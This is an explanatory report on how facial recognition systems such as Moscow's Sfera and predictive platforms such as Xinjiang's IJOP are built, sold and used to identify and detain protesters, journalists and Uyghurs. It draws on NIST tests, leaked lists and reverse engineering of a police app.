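# Facial recognition and predictive surveillance sold to governments and used against political dissidents

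## What are these systems, and who is involved in selling and using them?

Facial recognition software identifies people from images of their faces. Predictive data systems combine personal records, such as phone calls, journeys and payments, and pick out people for the police to investigate. Companies sell both to governments, usually as tools against crime and terrorism. Police in Russia and China have also used them to find, question and detain protesters, journalists and members of minorities whom the authorities distrust. Iran's security agencies have bought similar software. In 2019, 64 of 176 countries were using facial recognition for surveillance, according to *In focus*, an overview by the European civil-liberties group Statewatch.

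On 12 June 2022, the Russia Day holiday, Pyotr Ivanov was passing through Moscow on his way home to St Petersburg. He reported for SOTA, one of the few independent news outlets left in Russia. Police stopped him as soon as he entered the metro. Justice for Journalists' *Pyotr Ivanov*, an entry in a log of attacks on reporters, places the stop at Belorusskaya station. Ivanov told the International Press Institute that he had no unpaid fines or criminal record and had not joined any recent protest. The officers knew only that Sfera, the metro's facial recognition system, had flagged him. They let him go after several hours.

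SOTA soon found that the system's photograph of Ivanov came from a post on SOTA's own Telegram channel. The post was about the release of Ivanov and a colleague, whom police had detained that March while the two covered an anti-war demonstration. Police held 43 people in the metro on Russia Day. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022), a news story based on figures from the Russian monitoring group of that name, reports that officers told some of them about a "Russia Day bulletin". Officers made the science journalist Asya Kazantseva write a statement that people with earlier detentions should stay out of the metro on the holiday. Somebody had evidently drawn up a list, but the officers who stopped Ivanov could not tell him who had done so or on what grounds.

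### Matching faces and joining records

Facial recognition software locates a face in an image, extracts its features and compares them with those of stored photographs. The developer Yuri Malkov explains in OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022) that the software gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent. Somebody has to choose a match threshold, the score above which the software reports two faces as the same person. With a lower threshold, the police miss fewer of the people they want but get more false alerts, in which someone is wrongly matched to a person on their list. OVD-Info found a score of 78 per cent on a screenshot in a case file from Nizhny Novgorod. A lawyer the group consulted knew of no precise rule on how high the score must be before police may act on it.

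Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people whose appearance triggers an alert. This is what happened to Ivanov. In retrospective facial recognition, the police start with existing footage or photographs, of a march for instance, and run a one-to-many search, which compares one face with every face in a database, often of passport photographs, to identify the person. Searching old footage leads to post-event detention, which can come days or months after a protest. Live matching also makes preventive detention practical on a large scale. Preventive detention means holding a person to stop something they might do, such as attend a protest.

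Predictive data systems rely on data fusion, the joining of records from many sources into one file per person. China's police set out to do this nationally around 2000 with the Golden Shield, a programme of databases and networks that, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, was meant to connect information scattered across the force. Predictive policing uses the data to select people or places for police action before an offence is known. According to *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025), the Chinese systems draw on texts, calls, payments, flights, video, DNA swabs, mail deliveries, internet use, and even water and electricity consumption. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the police data system that flags people in Xinjiang, in north-west China.

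Governments tend to use facial recognition and predictive systems together because each makes the other more useful. Cameras and checkpoints supply a data system with sightings, and the data system flags people to stop. Some checkpoints in Xinjiang identify people by ID card or face and work with the IJOP as what officials call "filters" or "sieves", restricting people's movements according to the threat the authorities think they pose. Other records can also narrow a face search. Anton Maltsev, a computer-vision specialist, told OVD-Info that with phone billing data the police could compare a face with the tens of thousands of people who were near a protest instead of the millions who live in Moscow.

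Some face-matching products also do part of the data analysis. FindFace, made by the Russian company NtechLab, has a function called "interaction tracking". *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026), which draws on leaked company files, reports that in the version sold in Iran this function builds what the cybersecurity researcher Nima Fatemi calls a "social map" of a person's friends and relationships. According to the investigative outlet VSquare, leaked budget papers show that Russia's presidential administration planned to buy both face matching and data analysis for one project. The papers include a line for analysing video and photographs and for checking individuals for "destructive and/or disloyal behavior", and a plan to spend more than 80 million rubles a year on NtechLab software. They do not prove that anyone ran such checks.

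Phone spyware, which Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) treats separately from facial recognition, and internet censorship are outside the subject.

### The chain of supply

Several organisations usually stand between the factory that makes a chip and the officer who uses the system at a metro gate. How much blame each deserves depends a good deal on what it could have known and what it could still have changed.

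The first sellers in the supply chain are makers of chips, servers, hard drives and databases. Much of what they sell has many uses besides surveillance. *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, by the Reuters journalist Lena Masri, found that NtechLab and VisionLabs, two firms whose software Moscow has bought, have both used graphics chips from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia told Masri that it could not track every downstream use of its products. It has a point, because a chip maker has little control over chips that a distributor already owns. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, yet at least 129 shipments of its products arrived there through third parties between April and October of that year.

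A supplier with little control over its products may still know who uses them. Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, a 2025 account of foreign suppliers to China's police, includes an advertisement in which the disk maker Seagate offered drives "tailor made" for video systems, so that police could "control key persons". Seagate says it follows the relevant export controls and laws, but a company that advertises in those terms knows who its customers are and roughly what they do.

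Software developers know far more about what a system can do, since they decide which functions it has, but they may know less about the people it is used on. Anton Nazarkin, an executive at VisionLabs, told Masri that his company supplied Moscow through a third party, which he declined to name, and that he was unaware of any use in the metro beyond a voluntary fare-payment scheme. But the city's transport department had announced in December 2022 that Sfera uses VisionLabs technology, so the company could have found out. NtechLab's spokesperson said that customers manage its software independently. If so, the company may never see a watchlist, but it can still leave out a function, put conditions in a licence or withhold an update.

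TBIJ's *Online gig work is feeding Russia's surveillance machine* (2024) found that developers of the Russian technology relied partly on online gig workers in the global south, who did not know what they were helping to build.

An integrator assembles other firms' components into a working system for the buyer, and a reseller passes a product on, sometimes after adapting it. Because these companies deal directly with the customer, they tend to know the most about where a product ends up. In 2019 NtechLab authorised an Iranian start-up, Rasadco, as its "systems integration partner". Kama, which took over from Rasadco, sold FindFace licences to a firm that Abdelilah and Métézeau describe as a front for confidential state purchases. The licences had no end date, so the seller would never have the chance to refuse a renewal.

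A reseller can also become a competitor. The Chinese company Landasoft used to resell i2, IBM's software for police analysis. In emails later leaked to the Associated Press, Landasoft staff wrote that they had copied i2 and customised it for the Chinese market. Landasoft went on to sell the software that police used to flag and detain people in Xinjiang. IBM says it ended the relationship in 2014. A developer that cuts off a reseller with its own copy gives up whatever influence it had, but the product stays in use.

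The state operator has the most control because it writes the watchlist, can set the threshold and decides what officers do after an alert. But the operator is seldom a single body. In Moscow, the city's Department of Information Technologies supplies camera footage and the police make the arrests. In one case found by OVD-Info, an anti-extremism police officer testified that the department had sent footage of a rally and a list of potential protesters. OVD-Info could not establish whether the department or the police had taken the initiative. Sarkis Darbinyan of Roskomsvoboda, a Russian digital-rights organisation, told IPI that it was unclear even who had access to the system.

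Buyers and sellers of these systems disagree about what the products are for. A use is intended if the seller designed, adapted, marketed or contracted to provide the product for it. Any other use by the buyer is a misuse. IBM describes any current abuse of its older Chinese systems as "misuse" outside its control, but that claim can only be judged against the original designs, contracts and sales pitches.

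### Who counts as a dissident

In this report, a "dissident" is anyone the authorities target for peaceful political opposition, protest, petitioning (taking a grievance to officials), reporting or suspected disloyalty. Many of the people whom police find with these systems are not well-known opponents of a government. Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee, stood alone by a fountain in Moscow with a home-made poster that read, in part, "Peace to Ukraine". Over the following months, police repeatedly detained him in the metro. Ivanov was not protesting at all. People count as dissidents in this sense because of how the police have classified them, and they may learn of the classification only when an officer stops them.

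This report covers the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang, because the authorities suspect them of disloyalty. The authorities were holding up to one million people in "political education" camps there, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considered credible in 2019. *Five key allegations in the UN's Xinjiang report* recounts that the UN human rights office later described a "pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention" in the region. Few of the detainees whose files have leaked had done anything political. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, apparently all flagged by the IJOP. The reasons officials recorded included studying the Quran without permission, using a file-sharing app, switching off a phone repeatedly, and being "generally untrustworthy". One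 woman had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's.

Officials treated much of a population as suspected dissidents, sorting people by presumed loyalty. Human Rights Watch concludes from the list that the authorities held people until they could determine whether they were loyal and, if they were not, instil loyalty in them. It is fair to describe the detainees themselves as a persecuted ethnic and religious minority rather than as dissidents, because they had no quarrel with the state.

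The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity" and does not target any ethnicity. The region has suffered violence, including the bombing of a market in Urumqi in 2014. But officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining only about 10 per cent of the people on the Aksu list, and did not accuse even those people of committing, plotting or supporting a violent act.

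### What the evidence can and cannot show

Leaked files give the closest view of whom the authorities selected and why, but they tend to be incomplete and to come from people who cannot give their names. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 immediate relatives on the Aksu list, which strongly supports it, but when Human Rights Watch searched a court database for 20 people whose crimes the list recorded, it found none. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), could not verify some of the leaked Xinjiang documents and did not use any as the sole source for a finding.

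Human Rights Watch and the security firm Cure53 reverse engineered one version of the IJOP's mobile app, from November 2017, taking it apart to see how it worked. They had no password and no connection to the police servers. Reverse engineering gives good evidence of the questions and categories that programmers built into an app, but poor evidence of the results of using it.

Contracts and tender notices show who bought which system, when and for how much, but not whether anyone switched it on. Fatemi assumes that FindFace was running when Iranian forces killed protesters in January 2026, but nobody has been able to verify this on the ground. Sales brochures are even less reliable about how well a system works, and are more useful as evidence of what the seller thought the police wanted.

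Court records understate the use of facial recognition, at least in Russia. Masri reviewed more than 2,000 cases and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, yet OVD-Info found only six first-instance rulings from 2021 under the article on public rallies that mentioned facial recognition or something similar. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023), the European Court of Human Rights had to infer that police had used the technology on a Moscow protester, partly because nothing else explained how quickly they had identified him. Preventive detentions may never reach a court. Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and none had been charged.

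Testimony fills part of that gap. All but one of the 29 understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. But detainees can only repeat what an officer told them, and the officer may know very little. The people who speak are also not a random sample. Some have left the country, others have asked a rights group for help, and many more may be too frightened to talk. OHCHR held 40 in-depth interviews about Xinjiang, mostly remotely, and reported significant difficulty arranging them.

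I would treat the statistics with the most caution.

OVD-Info's figure of 141 preventive detentions in 2022 is a minimum, because the group can count only the cases it hears about. The Chinese government reports arresting 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, under laws that define terrorism very broadly. Neither figure comes with the number of faces scanned or the number of false alerts. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems, including Sfera and the IJOP, and found little public information on how either of those two had been evaluated. Without that information, outsiders can't use detention counts to work out how often the software picks the wrong person.

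## How does a face on camera lead to an arrest?

Police stopped Ivanov as soon as he entered the metro, so Sfera must have found his face in the video, matched it with a watchlist photograph and alerted the officers within moments. Products that do this work in much the same way but vary in quality. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests hundreds of them and publishes their error rates.

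### From a face to a score

The software first searches each video frame for faces, cuts them out and straightens them so that the eyes and mouth sit in a standard position. If someone is looking at the floor or is too far from the camera, the process may end here.

A neural network then turns the cropped image into a template, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. No single number stands for the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), developers train the network by showing it pairs of images and adjusting its parameters, typically tens of millions of them, so that two pictures of one person get a higher similarity score and pictures of two different people get a lower one. After enough training, the network can also compare people who never appeared in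 the training images, so the police can add a journalist to a watchlist with one photograph and no retraining.

Comparing two templates takes only simple arithmetic. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats the templates as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Suppose templates had only three numbers and the watchlist photograph's template were (2, 1, 2). For a passer-by whose template is (2, 2, 1), the top line of the formula is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Both arrows have length 3, so the score is 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or 0.89. A passer-by with the template (1, −2, 2) scores 4/9, or 0.44. With a match threshold of 0.7, the software sends an alert for the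 score of 0.89 but not for 0.44.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities. A score of 0.89 does not mean an 89 per cent chance that the two faces belong to one person. Each developer picks its own scale, which may run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 or even from 300 to 10,000, and a strict threshold in one version of a product may be lax in the next. A court could therefore learn very little from the score of 78 per cent in the Nizhny Novgorod case file without knowing how often that version of the software gives two strangers a score of 78 or more.

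According to NIST, operators usually pick a threshold to meet a target for false alarms, sometimes just to limit how many candidates their staff must review. That is a policy decision, and a security service that never has to answer for a wrongful stop has little reason to set a strict threshold except to save its officers' time.

An officer who gets an alert is supposed to check it, usually by comparing the camera image with the watchlist photograph. People are bad at this. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's tests, Grother (2026) reports that good algorithms far outperform humans at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the humans are tired, untrained, short of time or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. All four conditions may well apply to a police officer at a metro gate in rush hour. Checking the person's documents will usually expose a mistaken match, but by then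 the officer has already made the stop. The documents also cannot show whether the person should have been on the list.

### Searching during a protest and after it

In a live search, the software checks every passing face against a watchlist, and nearly all of those faces belong to people who are not on it. Officers must be nearby, because an alert is much less useful once the person has boarded a train.

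In a retrospective search, the software traditionally sets no minimum similarity score and returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, for somebody to review. If the protester is not in the database, it still returns eight faces, all of them wrong. NIST puts the false alarm rate of such a search at 100 per cent, which is why it says investigators need to compare the photographs themselves and look at other evidence before ruling people out.

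Other products apply a threshold but let the user lower it. Grother gives an example from Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to the police, in which a search with the threshold at 45 returns nothing and a second search at 42 returns two leads. Lowering the threshold is reasonable if the investigator treats the leads as weak. But an investigator under pressure to name someone can keep lowering it until a name turns up.

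With good recordings, retrospective search lets police wait until a protest is over, identify people over the following weeks and arrest them one at a time. To arrest people during a march, police need enough officers to deal with the crowd, and bystanders may film the arrests. If a search fails, police can repeat it when they get a better photograph or better software. Once they have a name, they can add that person's photograph to a watchlist and use the live system to look for them on the next public holiday.

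### A million faces in a day

Most faces that a live system scans belong to people the police are not looking for, so even a tiny error rate can produce many false alerts. If cameras scan a million faces in a day, 50 of them belong to people on the watchlist, and the software detects 90 per cent of those 50, the police get 45 correct alerts. The number of false alerts depends on how often the software wrongly flags one of the other 999,950 faces.

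| False alert rate per scan | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Stops per person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 | about 1,000 | about 4% | 23 |
| 0.01% | 45 | about 100 | about 31% | 3.2 |
| 0.001% | 45 | about 10 | about 82% | 1.2 |

A seller could truthfully say that the software in the top row gives the right answer for 99.9 per cent of passers-by. Police who acted on every alert would still stop the wrong person more than nine times out of ten.

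The false alert rate also depends on the length of the watchlist, because each scanned face could falsely match any entry. If the chance of confusing two strangers is f and there are N people on the list, the chance of at least one false match per scan is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when the result is small. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software set to confuse one pair of strangers in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 triggers a false alert, or five a day if 10,000 people visit. With the same list and setting, a metro that scans a million faces a day would get about 500 false alerts. If the police extended the list to 5,000 names, they would get about 5,000. Even a government that does not mind stopping innocent people would have to spend police time on the extra alerts if it added everyone who has ever been near a rally.

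Some algorithms keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the list grows, so the formula does not apply to them and an operator has to test the actual product. The table also assumes that detection stays at 90 per cent at every threshold, although a higher threshold means more misses. If the strictest setting reduced detection to 70 per cent, the police would get 35 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so 78 per cent of alerts would be correct.

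### What NIST's tests have found

With good photographs, the best software misses very few people. The Federation of American Scientists summarises NIST's results as about one error in 1,000, depending on conditions. The trade publication ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported a miss rate of 0.15 per cent for the Japanese company NEC in database searches. Weaker products also do reasonably well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes one-to-one comparison results from March 2026, in which an algorithm ranked just above the middle of more than 350 failed to match 1.08 per cent of pairs of border photographs of the same person. The test used a setting that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million.

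Companies heavily advertise their results in these tests. In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in NIST's latest one-to-many benchmark. But a buyer cannot tell from a ranking how many passers-by the product will wrongly flag at a particular station.

Facial recognition is much less accurate on poor images. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's account of an older round of tests, reports a best miss rate of 0.12 per cent on 12 million police mugshots. Neurotechnology's own algorithm missed 0.65 per cent of the mugshots and 24.12 per cent of photographs from kiosks, where people often do not face the camera squarely. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, which also draws on older results, found that 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99 per cent accurate on carefully posed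 photographs, but none were on unposed kiosk images.

Those figures probably overstate the problem today. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database of 12 million other people and had ten algorithms search for it using later pictures of him. By 2026 they could rank the right portrait first, with a high score, from a 2014 photograph taken in full profile. For some of his other pictures, most of the algorithms still failed, and one man's holiday photographs are not a representative sample, but turning away from the camera clearly protects people less than it used to.

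Facial recognition also tends to work less well when the stored photograph shows someone young, so a student whose only official photograph dates from school may be harder to find than an older lecturer. Grother found that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men when the stored photograph was ten years old and dated from their early teens. The algorithm worked best on people who were between 30 and 60 when the stored photograph was taken.

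False match rates vary much more between demographic groups than miss rates do. In the test that NIST described in December 2025, algorithms searched for visa-style photographs in a database of border photographs of about 350,000 people from four regions. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database produced a false match. At the same threshold, one algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40 per cent. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the Eastern European rate.

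Part of that 200-fold gap exists because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for a false match. But this accounts for only a factor of about three. When NIST adjusted for the size of each group, one algorithm was still about 60 times more likely to confuse two West African women than two European women, and another was about four times more likely.

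These gaps are not inevitable. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says they can arise when a group is under-represented in the training images, and NIST (2019) found that the algorithms with the smallest gaps in one-to-many searches were also among the most accurate. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, but this does not show how well they work on Uyghurs. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, so it would count a Uyghur born in Xinjiang as East Asian, along with people from Japan and Korea.

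### Why the street is different

NIST's demographic test uses fairly good photographs of people who knew they were being photographed. On the street, people look at their phones, wear hats and walk through shadows. Grother says a search with leading software will succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old and the new image falls within a "capture envelope" of acceptable angle, lighting, sharpness and so on. Images from a camera above a crowd will often fall outside that envelope.

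Bad images can produce false matches as well as help people escape notice. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels scoring highly against a photograph of a different person, and reports that false matches become more common as faces turn away from the camera. NIST's critics complain that its test images are too ideal. NIST replies that false match rates differ between groups even when the images are good, and that poor quality may widen or narrow the gap depending on the algorithm. Both sides have a point, so nobody can work out a metro system's false alert rate from a laboratory result alone.

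The number of false matches also depends on who is on the watchlist and who walks past the camera. NIST gives the example of a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with software that wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million. In searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men get a false match, although women make up a fifth of the entries. Something similar could happen if the police filled a watchlist with members of one minority and put the cameras in that minority's neighbourhoods.

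One of the few public records of facial recognition in ordinary use comes from the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used it to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the system had generated thousands of false matches, with higher rates in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. The Federation of American Scientists puts much of the blame on low-quality photographs, badly trained staff and the choice of where to install the cameras, problems that a better algorithm would not have fully solved.

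### Where the photographs come from

A one-to-many search can only find people whose photographs are in the database. Passports and driving licences are the most useful source for a government, because they cover most adults, show the face clearly and come with a name. Police files add anyone officers have photographed, so a person detained and photographed at one rally is easier to recognise at the next.

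Many of the other watchlist photos come from social media. Ivanov's came from his outlet's Telegram channel. Grother points out that face images are far easier to collect than fingerprints, since anyone can get them from conferences, weddings and company websites or take a picture in public. Clearview AI claims to have more than 70 billion face images from the internet. US immigration agents also use facial recognition to identify people and check their immigration status.

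An operator can start a file on someone without knowing their name. NIST describes a database entry as a template plus whatever information the operator attaches to it, and one of its sample entries is an unknown person seen in London on a certain date. An operator that keeps the templates of everyone who passes the camera can build a history of a face and add the name later.

Those histories can also show who travels with whom. If two strangers each enter the same station at a random moment in a two-hour rush every working day, they should pass the camera within ten seconds of each other about once in 360 working days. If it happens eight times in a month, chance is a poor explanation. They may be friends, or they may only live on the same street and catch the same train. Sightings together at several stations, at odd hours, are stronger evidence that they know each other. FindFace's "interaction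 tracking" offers police this general kind of analysis. False matches can distort the results, because each one adds a stranger's journey to somebody's file and may link that person to people they have never met.

### Would better accuracy solve the problem?

Better accuracy helps people whom the software would otherwise confuse with someone else. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. In the example above, cutting the false alert rate from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent would spare about 990 people a day from being stopped.

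It would not have helped Ivanov, because the photograph on the watchlist was of him and the software matched it correctly. If there was a mistake, it was putting him on the list. Whether an arrest is lawful depends on what the person has done and what the law allows, and a similarity score contains no information about either.

Greater accuracy may even make things worse for peaceful protesters. NIST observes that misses help criminals and hinder investigators, but they also help people whom the police have no good reason to look for. False alerts take up police time. A force that has to make more than 1,000 stops to find 45 people, about the number Moscow police held in the metro on Russia Day, will probably give up or save the system for serious crimes. If it needs only 55 stops, it can easily detain everyone on a list before a public holiday.

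The historian Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argues that the technology is too dangerous for police use whether or not it is accurate. His *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) cites a Washington Post investigation which found that officers routinely arrest the top match without investigating first, although their own rules treat a match as only a lead. He wants a complete ban. Even if accuracy is not a sufficient safeguard, that alone does not justify a ban, since the police also use these searches for purposes that few people would object to, such as identifying almost 3,000 missing children in New Delhi. The Federation of American Scientists prefers strict rules on when and how the police may search, which can work only where somebody can enforce them against the police.

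In a country without independent courts or newspapers, a false match may suit the authorities almost as well as a correct one. A woman stopped by mistake while walking past a demonstration learns that the police are using cameras to find protesters, and she may stay at home next time even if the officers apologise. She also can't tell that it was a mistake, because she knows only what the officer told her. The police lose little more than a few minutes of an officer's time on a false alert, whereas American forces risk lawsuits and bad publicity when they arrest the wrong person.

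## How does software select people for detention in advance?

Ivanov never found out who had put his photograph on Sfera's watchlist. In Xinjiang, the IJOP does much of the work of picking people out. It searches the whole population's records for people who fit the authorities' idea of a suspect and sends their names to local officials. Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the platform from procurement notices that the Xinjiang police had posted since August 2016. Kashgar prefecture appears to have been one of the first places to use it regularly.

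Procurement notices list the equipment the police ordered but contain little information about which behaviour the police were looking for. The best evidence on that comes from the mobile app officials use to exchange information with the platform.

### Taking the police app apart

Human Rights Watch obtained version 2.1.2.7762 of the app in early 2018 and reverse-engineered it with Cure53. The researchers rebuilt as many of the app's screens as they could and read the source code behind those that would not load. The app itself contained the forms and most of the drop-down menus, so the researchers could see what officials had to ask and which answers officials could record. Someone who knew the app recognised the rebuilt screens.

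Because the researchers never connected to the police servers, they saw only empty forms and a couple of mock entries, one about a suspect who had "repeatedly appeared in inappropriate locations". They could not see how the central system selects people to flag, and Human Rights Watch calls that system "largely a black box". In 2020 the group published screenshots that a Xinjiang official had taken of the app in use, with real alerts. Officials evidently did use these forms, but the screenshots show no more about the central system than the code did.

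### From a home visit to an alert

Officials collect much of the data in people's homes. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government agencies and state companies to visit residents regularly, and since October 2016 they have also required officials to stay overnight with Turkic Muslim families. During visits and investigations, officials use the app to record a person's height, blood type, car, bank account, relatives and political affiliation. They also record whether the person uses any of 51 network tools, mostly virtual private networks, which can get around internet censorship, and foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

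Officers who question people on the street have to say whether each person belongs to one of 36 "person types". These include people who made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, who have stopped using a smartphone, who collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", or who seldom use their front door.

Machines collect the rest of the information. Cameras and checkpoints record where people go, and some checkpoints have "data doors" that pick up the identifying numbers of phones without the owners' knowledge. Drivers must swipe an ID card to buy petrol. Police also search phones. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet said that officers stopped his car, plugged in his iPhone for five minutes and gave it back without explanation, and he never learned what content was illegal.

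The platform links these records through the national identity number. A car has a registered owner, a phone account has a registered user and an electricity meter belongs to a household, so the authorities can trace each to somebody's number. A petrol purchase, a phone call and a meter reading then end up in the same file, although three organisations recorded them.

Once the records are in one file, the platform can compare them. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system appears to work through simple if-then rules. For example, if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the platform prompts an officer to investigate.

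| What triggers an alert | How the platform detects it | Explanations the officer can choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Using someone else's car | The ID card swiped at the petrol station is not the owner's | Borrowed, bought or sold, rented, hired |
| Using someone else's phone | Unclear, perhaps through data doors | Lent to someone, account opened without permission |
| Unusual electricity use | Meter readings | New appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, "no explanation" |
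| An ID card that has gone "off-grid" | The platform loses track of the card | Work or school elsewhere, hospital, travel, criminal detention, political education |

In the last row, officials can explain a missing ID card by recording that its owner is in a political education camp, so the platform may send an officer to look for someone the authorities are already holding. This suggests the police had not linked their records nearly as well as they advertised.

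Many alerts concern people who have done nothing unusual themselves. Almost everyone in the app's "problematic" category is there because of a relative, such as one who has opened a new phone account, moved to another area or stayed abroad for more than 30 days. The police can therefore visit a woman because her brother changed his phone number.

An alert arrives on an official's phone as an "investigative mission". According to the Xinjiang Documentation Project at the University of British Columbia, the platform sends the names of the people it flags, called "pushed individuals", to police stations and home-visit offices, which pass them to the units where the people live and work. An official then questions the person or their family, fills in a form and records whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation. If the platform recognises someone at a checkpoint, the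 app gives an instruction to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

Aylin, a student abroad, told Human Rights Watch that an official had phoned her mother to ask how long she had had her number. When her mother said 11 years, the official said it was seven and accused her of lying. Frightened, she hung up. She then bought a new SIM card using her son's ID, which created the kind of mismatch the platform checks for. Two days later, the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

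### Who decides on the detention?

The platform flags people, but officials decide what happens to them after looking at their "general performance" and other information. Kang's *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that administrators questioned people, calculated their risk scores and sorted them into high, medium and low risk. Many used a 100-point scale and took points off for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. If each deduction were ten points, a clean-shaven 30-year-old Uyghur would have 80 points before anyone questioned him, and he could do nothing to regain the other 20.

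In May 2017, Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher in the regional capital, watched a local official use a computer that showed residents' names with tags such as "Goes out at night" and "Overseas phone". When the official clicked a button marked "Push Alert", the screen filled with names. The official explained that the authorities would detain and interrogate these people over suspected links to terrorism. Attendance at the compulsory weekly flag-raising in Sidik's compound later fell from 400 to just over 100 as the police arrested her neighbours.

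Article 37 of China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in these detentions. Police and other administrative officials made the decision alone, and the people they detained had no lawyer and no hearing.

### The Aksu and Karakax lists

The Aksu List is a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people whom the authorities detained for the kinds of behaviour the app treats as suspicious. Radio Free Asia's Uyghur Service received it from an anonymous source in Xinjiang in late 2018 and gave it to Human Rights Watch in August 2020. The spreadsheet, titled "List of IJOP Trainees", gives each person's date of detention, the batch in which the IJOP picked them out and a reason, usually a sentence or two long. About half of those listed are women. On the day with the most detentions, the authorities detained well over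 100 of the people on the list.

Relatives abroad recognised 18 people on the list, and Human Rights Watch also checked it in other ways. It compared nearly 200 ID numbers with a public court blacklist and found two matches, about the same rate as for a similar leaked file. It looked up 27 Chinese mobile numbers and found 14 on the messaging service WeChat, most of them belonging to people who appeared to be Uyghurs from Aksu. The source had also supplied recordings with coordinates inside a building complex that an Australian think tank had already identified as a camp. A forger would have had trouble getting all of these details right, although the two ID matches are weak evidence on their own.

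Human Rights Watch uses the name Ms. T for the woman on the list whose sister had called her from abroad. The IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries", and her entry records the length of the March 2017 calls to the second. The sister told the researchers that police had interrogated Ms. T around the time of her detention and had asked specifically about the relative abroad. The sisters have had no direct contact since. Ms. T's sister has heard that Ms. T now works in a factory and is allowed home only at weekends, and believes she is there against her will.

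Officials listed about 10 per cent of the people for "terrorism" or "extremism". According to the list, only about one in five of these had downloaded or shared forbidden material, which the list does not describe. The rest were related to somebody who had done so, or to somebody detained for terrorism. Officials therefore accused only roughly 40 people, or 2 per cent of the list, of extremist conduct of their own. Other entries cite conduct from decades earlier. One man was in a camp because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and later let his wife wear a veil. Another had failed to pay rent on his land.

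The Karakax List, a leaked file from around June 2019, concerns people already detained for having relatives abroad. In it, officials assessed whether each person should remain in detention and referred repeatedly to the IJOP. The platform therefore helped officials decide whether to keep holding people, in addition to helping them choose whom to detain.

### One week in June 2017

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published a third leak, the China Cables, a set of secret documents that includes four bulletins on the daily running of the IJOP. Linguists and a specialist in classified Chinese documents judged the documents authentic. From 19 to 25 June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, according to the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform"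 Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*.

Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training", the official term for the camps. They placed another 706 in criminal detention and 2,096 under "preventative surveillance". They described 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained". These figures do not account for the remaining 419 people.

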